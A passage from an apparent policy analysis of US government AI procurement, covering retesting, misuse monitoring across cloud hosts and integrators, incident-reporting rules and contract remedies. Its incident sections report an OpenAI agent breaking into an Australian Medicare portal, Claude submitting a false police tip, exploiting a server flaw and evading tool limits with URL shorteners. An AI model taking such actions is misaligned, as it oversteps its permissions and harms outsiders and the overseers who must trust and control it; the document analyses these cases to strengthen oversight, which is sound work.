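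A model's behaviour is more likely to carry over if the developer's training taught it something broader than the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the test had them act rather than advise. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

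Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and often changes Claude's character only in narrow contexts. An agency could therefore ask whether the developer trained on cases resembling its safety tests, and give more weight to audits that used cases unlike those in training. A test's setting also affects how far its results apply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. This is good evidence for coding agents but much weaker evidence for a system that handles benefit claims.

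An integrator can also make a system safer than the developer's tests suggest. The caseworkers' assistant cannot send a letter, so a person would have to approve a bad draft before it could do harm. Narrow permissions also help, because a model without access to payment records cannot change them. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents behaved more safely after 5 to 10 routine tasks, with no loss of usefulness. An integrator could run such tasks before giving staff access, and should test the agent's first task of the day separately from later ones.

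### When to retest and how

The safety documentation proposed in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) would state that its results apply only to one specific release, and would require new tests after fine-tuning or merging. Lee and colleagues recommend retesting an agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or control software change. Together these make a workable list of triggers, with filters, compression and document collections added. A further paragraph of the illustrative safety clause could use it. This is not agency text:

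> (j) Retesting. The Contractor must test the complete application before first use and before any change to the Covered Model's weights or compression, or to the application's system instructions, filters, tools, control software or document collections. The Contractor must send the same requests to the application and to the Covered Model without the Contractor's changes, and give the Contracting Officer both sets of results. The schedule may exempt minor changes, such as adding a document to an approved collection.

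Comparing the modified system with the unchanged model lets the agency see whether the integrator caused a problem or the model already had it. The comparison needs enough test requests, because a system that gives no harmful answers to 50 requests could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 6%. If it gives none to 300, that figure falls to about 1%.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that different safety tests led to different conclusions about the same kind of change to a model. They also found that fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety questions incoherently and that automated judges scored those answers unreliably. The integrator should therefore use at least two tests and have people read a sample of the answers. To test agents, it could adapt *OpenAgentSafety* (2025),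 a set of 356 tasks that gives a model real tools inside an isolated computer environment.

The integrator may need permission to run these tests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their study because the study's questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. An integrator that sends hundreds of harmful requests through its ordinary account could lose its access. The agency should therefore require the integrator to get written consent from the host, and from the developer if necessary, before awarding the contract.

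In the caseworkers' assistant, the integrator has changed the instructions, documents, tools and filters but not the model's weights. The agency can rely on the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities if those tests used strong scaffolding, but it needs new test results for almost all of the assistant's behaviour.

| Change | Developer evidence that still counts | Who retests | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
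| System instructions | Capability limits; how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones | Integrator | Safe and unsafe requests under the final instructions, including long work records that contain mistakes |
| Retrieved documents | Capability limits, unless the documents supply specialist knowledge; refusal results without documents, as a baseline only | Integrator, with the agency identifying sensitive passages | Requests for the most sensitive material in the collection |
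| Tools and agent loops | Capability limits found with equally strong scaffolding and similar tools | Integrator; the developer if the tools could add a dangerous capability | Complete tasks in an isolated copy of the system, with and without an adaptive attack |
| Filter removed | Results for the model without that filter | Integrator, or the host if it removed the filter | Harmful requests and known attacks on the system as deployed |
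| Filter added | Nearly all results, as a worst case | Integrator | Legitimate requests that the filter might block, and a sample of attacks |
| Compression | Capability limits, as a rough ceiling; refusal results only if the developer tested the same copy | Host, or the integrator if the host will not | The same requests to the compressed copy and the original, comparing overall rates |
| Fine-tuning | Capability limits, if the new data contain no dangerous specialist knowledge; no behaviour results | Integrator; the developer if the data could add a dangerous capability | Refusals, questions unrelated to the training data, and a human check of sample answers, on the exact copy in use |

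## Monitoring use that the developer cannot see

Retesting happens before staff use an application, so finding later misuse requires someone to monitor prompts and answers. The developer often can't. In most cloud-hosted deployments, and on at least some classified networks, it receives none of the agency's prompts, and GSA's data clause gives it a legal reason not to ask for them. A duty to detect misuse should therefore go to a firm or office that can see the prompts and answers.

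### What the developer receives on each route

When an agency buys directly, or through a reseller that only takes the order, the developer runs the model and every prompt passes through its systems. The developer's staff do not necessarily read the prompts, and the contract may limit what the developer can keep or read. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has automatic safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

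The developer sees much less when a cloud host runs the model. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that Amazon puts each developer's models on Bedrock in accounts that the developer cannot enter. Bedrock now stores customers' inputs and outputs for some models, although the same article says it doesn't. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Amazon's staff do this review. AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon keeps all prompts and answers for these models for up to 30 days and does not share them with Anthropic. Bedrock blocks customers' requests to these models unless they turn retention on.

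Amazon keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. An integrator that upgraded from it to Fable 5.2 would therefore change how Amazon handles the agency's data as well as how the model behaves. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier flags, again for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Microsoft's 2025 documentation described a similar division of work for OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI could not see customers' prompts, but Microsoft could store them for up to 30 days and have its staff review suspicious ones. Approved customers could opt out of this storage and review. Google also reserved the right to log suspicious prompts on its cloud. Google both develops and hosts Gemini, so the developer can see whatever the host can.

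These are the hosts' general terms, and their government regions may have different ones. On Bedrock, a customer's retention setting applies only to the region where the customer sets it. A contracting officer should ask for the written terms for the exact model and region in the order.

| Supply route | What the developer can see | Who else can see the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | All traffic, unless the contract or settings limit what it keeps or reads | Agency |
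| Order-taking reseller | The same | Agency |
| Cloud-hosted model | Usually no prompts, but perhaps billing records such as token counts | Host and agency |
| Integrator's application | The same | Integrator, host and agency |
| Classified network | Nothing, in Anthropic's case; OpenAI says it monitors its own deployment | Agency and cleared contractors |

### Technical barriers and promises not to look

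A developer may be technically unable to see an agency's prompts, or it may only have promised not to look. Amazon's arrangements for the Fable models involve both technical and policy limits. Anthropic cannot enter the accounts where its models run, but Amazon holds a copy of the traffic and is stopped from sharing it with Anthropic only by its own policy. That policy has already changed once. In June 2026, AWS offered a setting that let it share customers' data with developers, and some models required it. By November, the setting still existed, but Amazon no longer shared any data under it.

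An agency worried mainly about secrecy should prefer a technical barrier, because it cannot easily check whether a supplier has kept a promise not to look. But a barrier is harder to remove when the agency needs the developer's help. If the host has a copy of the traffic, the agency can let the developer examine a few exchanges after a serious incident. Otherwise, it has to rely on its own logs or the integrator's.

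### Anthropic's evidence and the Minab strike

The best evidence that a developer can have no view of how its model is used comes from Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, told the court in a March 2026 declaration that the company had no back door or remote "kill switch". *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that he also said its staff could not log into a Pentagon system or read military users' prompts. They could supply updates only if the government and its cloud provider approved. Anthropic made the same argument to the appeals court in Washington in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

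Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the government did not rebut it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can fix it only by training a replacement. If the company discovered a dangerous fault, the old model could stay in use until the government accepted the replacement.

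In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The missile, probably a US-made Tomahawk, killed about 120 children on 28 February 2026. US forces were using Palantir's Maven system, which relied on Claude and other AI tools to propose and rank targets. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," Amodei told Bloomberg, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

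Amodei also said he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision had been obeyed. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. The objection is fair, because he could know the rules without knowing whether anyone had followed them that day.

There is no public proof that Claude contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Any records that could settle the question are with the Pentagon and perhaps Palantir, so a contract term requiring Anthropic to report Claude's part in the strike would have produced no information.

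Monitoring for misuse might not have helped either, because a request to rank targets for people to approve would have looked like permitted work. US officials have told reporters that outdated intelligence was partly to blame. A filter for forbidden requests would not detect that a building on a target list had become a school. Someone with access to current intelligence would have to check for such errors.

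### How data protection limits monitoring

Anyone monitoring for misuse wants to know who made a request, when, and about what. A single prompt often shows little, because a person who wants malware can split the work into harmless-looking pieces and send them over several days or from several accounts. The monitor has to store and combine records to find the pattern, but a data clause is meant to stop outsiders from compiling that kind of information about the government's work.

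BSA complained about this conflict in its comments on GSA's June draft. The draft treated many logs and telemetry, the automatic records of how a service is running, as government data. BSA warned that rules on storage, deletion and human access might then apply to routine security records, even those containing nothing the government had written. Providers could find it harder to detect attacks. The draft also did not expressly list security as a permitted use. BSA thought the term "government usage context" was so vague that it could cover almost any measurement of the government's use of a model.

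BSA's security argument is convincing because a provider that cannot keep records of suspicious activity will struggle to stop it. But BSA also asked for permission to use the same data to develop and improve its members' products. Misuse monitoring does not require that, and an agency can allow the security use while refusing the commercial one.

GSA's final clause partly meets the objection. It excludes technical system-level information from the model's protected outputs, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause's definition of Government Usage Context also covers conclusions that can be drawn only by combining several records. Will reports that this was one part of the test Tillipman proposed at the July listening session.

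The rule on combined records matters most for monitoring. It would probably protect an hourly count of one agency's requests about software flaws, because the count could show when a government security team was preparing an operation. A yearly count for the whole government would be safer to share but would not help anyone find a misused account. Firms can use GSA's definition to identify which records need protection, but the records most useful for detecting misuse will often reveal the most about the government's work.

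A developer might even turn down prompts that an agency was willing to share, because receiving them could bring it under GSA's clause.

### Four ways to monitor without giving the developer everything

**The cloud host can monitor use**, as Amazon does when it reviews Fable traffic. The host can catch blatant misuse and compare activity across its own customers, but it knows less about the model than the developer does and cannot see traffic on rival clouds. It may also be unable to tell an integrator's users apart, since they can all reach the model through one account. When AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account and may suspend access if nobody answers. In an integrator's application, that address normally belongs to the integrator, so the agency might not learn of the problem until its assistant stops working.

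Monitoring reduces secrecy because the host stores the agency's prompts and the host's employees may read them. Amazon exempts customers in its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme from this storage, but it plans to end the exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 on 31 December 2026. It then plans to let these customers control the encryption keys and keep the records in their own storage, where automatic checks could still run. This would suit an agency that accepts monitoring but does not want the host to hold its records.

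**The agency monitors use and sends summaries to the developer.** The agency knows which employees have a lawful reason to ask about malware or disease, so it can judge suspicious requests better than an outsider. Only the summaries leave its control, but they need broad categories and long reporting periods to avoid revealing Government Usage Context. The agency would also be reporting on itself. If senior officials had ordered a use that the developer's policy forbids, their staff would be unlikely to report it. An inspector general could check a sample of the logs against the summaries, which would help with ordinary misuse but might not be enough in a dispute over surveillance.

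**Cleared developer staff monitor inside the government's systems.** OpenAI describes roughly this arrangement for its Pentagon deployment. According to Tillipman, it says that it controls monitoring through its own safeguards, keeps cleared personnel involved, and can independently verify that nobody crosses its limits. This arrangement should catch the most violations, because people who understand the model can examine real requests, but it also exposes the most government information to the developer. Clearance is also slow. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. Cleared employees may not be able to tell the colleagues who train the model what they find.

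The government could also withdraw its cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman takes this to mean that the government tolerates the safeguards without being bound by them. A contract that relies on cleared staff should therefore give those staff a right of access that officials cannot cancel informally.

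The developer can supply classifiers that run inside the government's systems, as Claude Gov's risk-scoring filter already does. Prompts never leave the government's control, and the classifier can check every one of them. But the developer cannot learn which warnings were false or which attacks the classifier missed, so the classifier will become less accurate as users and attackers change their methods. The agency could report error rates to the developer without sharing the prompts. The scores also help only if someone reads them, so the contract should name the office that will.

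| Arrangement | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Who outside the agency sees prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host monitors | Obvious misuse and patterns across the host's customers | Misuse that needs knowledge of the agency's work | Host's reviewers |
| Agency monitors and sends summaries | Staff acting outside their duties | Misuse that senior officials approve; unfamiliar technical dangers | Nobody |
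| Cleared developer staff | Subtle misuse and faults in the model | Patterns on networks they cannot enter | A few developer employees |
| Developer's classifiers | Known kinds of dangerous request | New methods of misuse; factual errors in permitted work | Nobody |

For an unclassified system, the cheapest sensible combination is monitoring by the host and agency logs that identify each user. A classified system needs at least the developer's classifiers, and also cleared staff if the model could help with something as serious as a biological weapon. The agency should always keep its own logs, because the other arrangements depend on firms that may change their terms.

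### Duties to leave out of the developer's promise

A developer that cannot see an agency's use should not have to promise to:

- detect misuse by the agency's staff
- report incidents that nobody has told it about
- attest that the agency followed the usage policy
- suspend an individual user
- measure whether the deployed application is getting worse.

A careful developer will refuse to sign a clause that includes these duties, but a careless one may sign it and leave the agency believing that someone is monitoring use. The developer can still test each model before release, supply and update classifiers, investigate reports it receives, and warn hosts about faults it discovers through other customers.

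The developer can also use its bargaining power to make someone else monitor. Anthropic cannot see Fable traffic on Bedrock, but Amazon has to review that traffic to offer the models. A safety condition could require the developer to put a similar term in its licence with every host that serves the government. The developer controls which terms it offers, and Anthropic's terms with Amazon show that at least one large host will agree to such a term.

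The illustrative safety clause needs an adjustment here. It requires the developer to follow its published safety framework, and a framework may itself promise to monitor how customers use a released model. The developer could not keep that promise on a network it cannot enter. A further paragraph could move the duty. This is not agency text:

> (k) Monitoring. The schedule must name the firm or office that monitors use of the Covered Model for serious misuse, and state which records it may keep, for how long, and who may read them. The named firm or office may use Government Data for this monitoring but not to develop or improve products. If the Model Developer cannot observe the Government's use, the named firm or office must perform any monitoring that the published safety framework requires, and paragraph (c)(3) applies only to incidents that the Model Developer learns about.

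The contracting officer would have to check that the permission to use Government Data is consistent with GSA's clause.

For the caseworkers' assistant, the benefits agency could name the integrator as the main monitor, because the integrator's logs show which caseworker made each request. The host would run its usual checks, and the integrator would have to pass all the host's warnings to the agency. The case files contain medical and financial details, so the agency should find out before award whether the chosen model requires the host to store prompts for 30 days. If the agency can't accept that storage, it could choose a model without the requirement and have the integrator run its own classifier. Every three months, the developer would get a count of confirmed serious misuse in a few broad categories, with no names or case details.

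## Getting incident reports from the developer to the agency

Whoever discovers a dangerous fault in a model still has to tell the agencies that use it. The illustrative safety clause requires the developer to report "serious safety incidents", but it does not define the term or set a deadline. For more than a decade, the Defense Department has required its contractors, including subcontractors several tiers below the prime contractor, to report cyber incidents. Its method of routing reports would work well for AI incidents, but many of them would not meet its criteria for what must be reported.

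### The Pentagon's 72-hour rule

The rule is a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. It kept its number when the department rewrote its purchasing rules, and JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* lists it among the clauses that stayed the same. The current text, dated June 2026, is in the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*.

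The clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise an information system or the information on it, or that have an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on either. A contractor must report an incident that affects covered defence information (broadly, sensitive but unclassified information handled for a contract) or a covered system, which is one run by or for the contractor that holds such information. This definition excludes classified networks. The contractor must also report an incident that affects its ability to provide support the contract designates as operationally critical.

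The contractor has 72 hours from discovery to report the incident on a Defense Department website. It must also search its network for signs of compromise and identify the computers, data and user accounts involved. Filing requires a department-approved digital certificate, so a firm that applies for one only after its first incident could lose much of the 72 hours.

The contractor must then keep images of the affected systems, and any relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after submitting the report. This gives the department time to request the evidence or decline it. If the department wants to do a forensic analysis, the contractor must give the department access to the information and equipment it needs.

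The flowdown paragraph covers subcontracts "or similar contractual instruments" that involve covered defence information or operationally critical support, including commercial ones. The phrase "similar contractual instruments" serves much the same purpose as the broad definition of "subcontract" in the illustrative safety clause. The contractor must pass the clause down unaltered, except for the names of the parties.

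A subcontractor reports directly to the department, which automatically assigns the report a number. The subcontractor must give that number to the firm above it as soon as practicable, so the prime contractor learns that an incident has happened without necessarily receiving the details. This would suit model developers, who may not want to describe a weakness to a cloud host that competes with them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all train their own models as well as hosting other firms' models.

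A separate rule covers outside cloud providers. A contractor that uses one for covered defence information must "require and ensure" that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate level. The provider must also follow the paragraphs on reporting, malicious software, evidence, forensic access and damage assessment. The list omits the flowdown paragraph, so the rule does not require the provider to pass these duties on to its own suppliers. An AI clause copied from this rule could therefore bind the cloud host but not the developer.

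The department must also protect information that identifies the reporting contractor or reveals its trade secrets, although it may share it with organisations the incident could affect and with investigators. A companion clause, 252.204-7009, covers outside firms that help the department handle the reports. It makes the reporting contractor a third-party beneficiary of those firms' confidentiality agreements, so the contractor can sue them even though it has no contract with them. The illustrative safety clause uses a similar mechanism to let the government enforce the developer's promise.

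### Problems with the reporting system

In a November 2022 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had experienced more than 12,000 cyber incidents since 2015. The department's reporting system often held incomplete information, and the department could not always show that it had told the appropriate leaders about critical incidents. The auditors attributed these problems to the department's failure to make one organisation responsible for proper reporting.

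Those findings show that a deadline for suppliers is of limited use if nobody at the agency is responsible for checking the reports and passing them on. They concern the department's own incidents, so they are not evidence that contractors ignore the 72-hour deadline.

The department also depends on contractors to notice their own breaches. In July 2026 it suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification programme, which was due to begin in November. Purchasing offices may still ask for self-assessments, and the clause's basic security requirements remain. The department can easily tell from the dates when a report is late, but it may never learn of an incident that a contractor failed to report.

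### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

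Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took about 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it.

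According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI's reason for the second delay was that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. The company has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

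The government was slow too. OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it until a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages for an Anthropic task. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a killing, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

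Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent it, almost as long as the 83 days in the Medicare case.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this type of behaviour. It describes Claude submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It briefed the White House on the cases involving US government websites and notified each agency concerned. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so an agency could not rely on the public report to learn that its website was involved.

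Both incidents happened during the developer's own work, with no customer, host or integrator involved, so a clause limited to incidents in the agency's application would not have covered them. But an agency using the same model would want to know that the model had broken into a server or sent the police false information.

### Which rules would have required a report

The Medicare breach fits the Pentagon's definition of a cyber incident, but the duty to report depends partly on whose system is affected. The agent broke into the Australian government's system, and there is no sign that it harmed OpenAI's own. If that system had belonged to a US defence contractor and held covered information, the contractor would have had to report the breach only after discovering it. OpenAI, which found the breach first, would have had no duty under the clause to tell anyone.

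The Philadelphia case is further from the clause's purpose because Claude used a public form and nobody broke into anything. A lawyer might argue that a false tip has an adverse effect on the information in police records, but the affected system did not belong to a defence contractor.

GSA's clause would not have covered either case. It requires 72-hour notice only for a material violation of the clause, and a developer's internal experiment with no Government Data does not violate it. PubKGroup, a procurement news service, lists a "72-hour incident notification" in its summary of the June draft. The word "incident" might have covered some events that broke no terms, but the draft dealt with data protection, so it would probably have missed these two cases as well.

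Two states require developers themselves to report incidents, so these duties apply on all four supply routes without a flowdown clause. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

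California's definition includes four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

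New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents but is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027.

The Medicare breach and the false tip probably fall below both states' thresholds, since neither caused death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The deception category might apply if the Medicare agent misled OpenAI to avoid its monitoring, but there is no public evidence that it did. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model and may not have used enough computing power to be covered.

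| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Would it have covered the two cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Cyber incident affecting the contractor's covered systems, covered information or critical support | 72 hours from discovery | Defense Department | No |
| GSA's AI clause | Material violation of the clause | 72 hours | Contracting officer | No |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours for imminent danger | State emergency office, or another authority for imminent danger | Probably not |
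| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | State government | Probably not |

Even when a developer must report an incident to a state, the federal agency using its model may not hear about it. The states' high thresholds suit laws about catastrophes, but a benefits agency needs to know about faults that could harm a few hundred claimants. The state duties may also change, because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state AI laws. An agency should write its own reporting duty into the contract and treat any state report as extra evidence.

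### Nine days through the supply chain

Suppose each firm in the running example has 72 hours to pass an incident report to the next and uses all of it. The developer tells the host on day three, the host tells the integrator on day six, and the integrator tells the benefits agency on day nine. A reseller between the integrator and the agency would add three more days. If the developer reports directly to the agency, the agency hears by day three.

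The longer route is also less reliable. If each of the three firms independently has a 90% chance of forwarding the report on time, the chance that all three do so is 0.9³, or about 73%. The six extra days would normally include about four working days. In that time, an assistant that drafts 200 letters a day for caseworkers would produce about 800 more before the agency learned of the fault.

But a reporting deadline starts only when someone finds the incident. The table shows how different rules would apply to the Medicare dates if OpenAI's model had reached an agency through a host and an integrator.

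| Rule | Days to discover | Days to report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 | 29 | 83 |
| 72 hours for each of three firms | 54 | 9 | 63 |
| 72 hours, reported directly | 54 | 3 | 57 |
| Review within 30 days of each run, then a direct report within 72 hours | 30 | 3 | 33 |

Direct reporting would have saved 26 days. A 30-day limit on reviews would have saved another 24 if the review had found the problem. The limit would be a new expense for developers, which would have to rely mostly on automated checks because people cannot read billions of runs. An agency could apply the requirement only to agents that can reach the live internet, where a mistake can affect outsiders.

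One reasonable objection to direct reporting is that early reports are often wrong. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would address this, as long as the agency doesn't treat the first notice as final. Another is that a developer with hundreds of federal customers might have to send hundreds of notices about one fault. The Pentagon avoids this by taking reports through a single website, and civilian agencies could agree on a shared office to receive AI incident reports.

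The integrator will also want to know about an incident, since it may need to switch off a tool or change its instructions. If it received only a report number, it would know that there is a problem but might not know what to do. The developer should send the integrator any safety instructions it needs, even if it keeps the rest of the report confidential.

### A definition and a routing rule

A definition that is too broad would bury the agency in trivial reports. Anthropic's report includes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Researchers should study that behaviour, but an agency doesn't need a notice within three days each time it happens. The following paragraph of the illustrative clause requires harm, an effect on an outsider or help with a serious danger. Again, it is not agency text:

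> (l) Incident reports. (1) A "serious safety incident" is an event in which a Covered Model, or a test version of it, (i) contributes to death, serious injury or major financial loss; (ii) enters or alters a computer system without permission, or sends false information to a public authority; (iii) evades a safeguard, a monitor or an instruction to stop, and affects someone outside the firm operating it; or (iv) gives substantial help with a danger named in the published safety framework. An event may qualify without an intrusion, bad intent or a breach of contract, and may occur during the Model Developer's own training or testing.
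>
> (2) A firm that learns of a serious safety incident must report the known facts directly to the incident office named in the schedule within 72 hours, and send a fuller report within 15 days. It must give the report number and any urgent safety instructions to the firm above it. If the incident affected another federal agency, the firm must also notify that agency within the same 72 hours.
>
> (3) The Model Developer must review its own agents' activity on the live internet within 30 days of each run.
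>
> (4) Each firm must keep its relevant prompts, outputs, tool records and version details for at least 90 days after the first report. A report is not an admission of breach.

Under paragraph (c)(3) of the illustrative clause, the developer's reports go to the contracting officer, so the schedule should require the incident office to forward them. The office needs someone on duty on weekends. It should acknowledge each report within a day so that a developer that hears nothing knows to try another contact.

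Philadelphia's false tip would count as a serious safety incident for any agency using Haiku 4.5. The Medicare breach would count only if OpenAI's internal agent ran on a version of the model the agency was using. An agency could extend the definition to every model the developer trains, because a breach by one model may reveal weak controls throughout the company. Developers would resist this broader definition more strongly, since they would have to tell customers about unreleased models.

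The terms "substantial help" and "major financial loss" in the definition require judgement, and a developer will be tempted to judge in its own favour. The schedule can give examples and a dollar amount. It can also require a report in doubtful cases. The developer will find this easier to accept because of the promise that a report is not an admission of breach.

The duty to keep evidence works only if the evidence still exists when someone discovers the incident. A host that deletes its copies of prompts after 30 days would have deleted those from the Medicare breach before OpenAI found it. The integrator should therefore keep ordinary logs from the caseworkers' assistant for at least six months, under the agency's control. Reports to the developer or other firms can leave out claimants' details unless an investigator needs them.

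If the developer discovered on a Monday that the model behind the assistant sometimes submits forms it should leave as drafts, the benefits agency would hear about it by Thursday. The assistant cannot send letters, so the agency might keep using it and warn caseworkers to check for missing drafts. An agency whose system can file forms on its own would probably switch off automatic filing the day it heard.

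## What the agency can do when the developer breaks a condition

If an agency learns from an incident report or a system card that the developer skipped a promised safety test, it can usually act only against its prime contractor. It can stop using the model, end the order and perhaps recover some costs. The agency normally has no contract claim against the developer unless an earlier agreement gave it one.

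### A dropped test in the running example

Suppose the developer promises in its published safety framework to test every model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release. Three months into the benefits agency's order, the developer skips the test to release a new version before a rival does. The host retires the old version, and the integrator moves the caseworkers' assistant to the new one. Neither the host nor the integrator could have made the developer run the test. The table shows who is in breach under three versions of the paperwork.

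| Agreement | Integrator promised the test; no flowdown | Integrator promised best efforts to obtain it; no flowdown | Every firm promised the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and integrator | Integrator in breach | No breach, if it made a real effort | Integrator in breach |
| Integrator and host | No breach | No breach | Host in breach |
| Host and developer | No breach | No breach | Developer in breach |

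If only the integrator made the promise, the integrator is in breach even though it did nothing wrong, because liability for breaking a contract does not usually depend on fault. FAR 52.212-4, the standard clause for commercial purchases, excuses failures that a contractor could not control and did not cause, such as those due to fires or epidemics. The integrator could argue that the clause covers a failure caused by the developer's decision. But the flu vaccine case suggests that a contractor is responsible for the suppliers it depends on, and this developer chose to skip the test.

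The integrator would then have nobody to recover its losses from. *GSA's New AI Clause*, a Baker Botts commentary on the March draft, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for its AI provider, even though its only agreement with that provider was a click-through contract it could not negotiate.

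If every firm made the promise, each can claim against its own supplier, but commercial terms often limit a supplier's liability to about a year's fees. Suppose the host's liability is limited to the $300,000 it earns from the order. If the agency recovers $1 million from the integrator, the integrator can recover at most $300,000 from the host and must bear the other $700,000.

If the integrator promises only its best efforts, nobody may be liable, because the integrator may only have to show that it asked for the evidence. An agency that copies this standard from GSA's clause into a safety condition can lose its only contract claim. To avoid this, the agency could require the evidence before a version goes into service, so that it can refuse an untested version without proving that anyone was at fault.

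The developer may still face state penalties. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks and sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and the agency would receive none of the money.

### Claims against a firm that signed nothing with the government

Most of the leading cases on privity in federal contracting involve suppliers trying to sue the government. In *United States v. Johnson Controls* (1983), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract disputes, held that a construction subcontractor could not bring its claim directly against the government. Under the same principle, the government normally cannot sue a subcontractor for breach of the subcontract.

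The court distinguished an earlier Supreme Court case, *Kern-Limerick v. Scurlock* (1954), in which a contractor bought tractors as the Navy's purchasing agent. The contract made that relationship clear and made the government directly liable to the seller for the price. An integrator that buys model access on its own account is not acting as the government's purchasing agent, and the government is not directly liable to the seller.

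The False Claims Act lets the government sue a company it has no contract with if that company's lie led to a false claim for payment. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a subcontractor sold falsely marked electron tubes to a prime contractor, which used them in radio kits for the Army and billed the government. The Supreme Court treated the subcontractor as liable for causing the false claims, although it had never billed the government. A developer that signs a false attestation, knowing that the integrator will use it to get paid, could be liable in the same way, but one that drops a test without making a false statement probably would not be.

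The agency also has to respond promptly. Under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), if the government keeps paying in full after learning that a contractor has broken a requirement, the payments are strong evidence that the requirement did not matter to its decision to pay. The benefits agency should therefore object in writing as soon as it learns of the missing test, even if it needs to keep the assistant running for a few weeks.

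### When the government is an intended beneficiary

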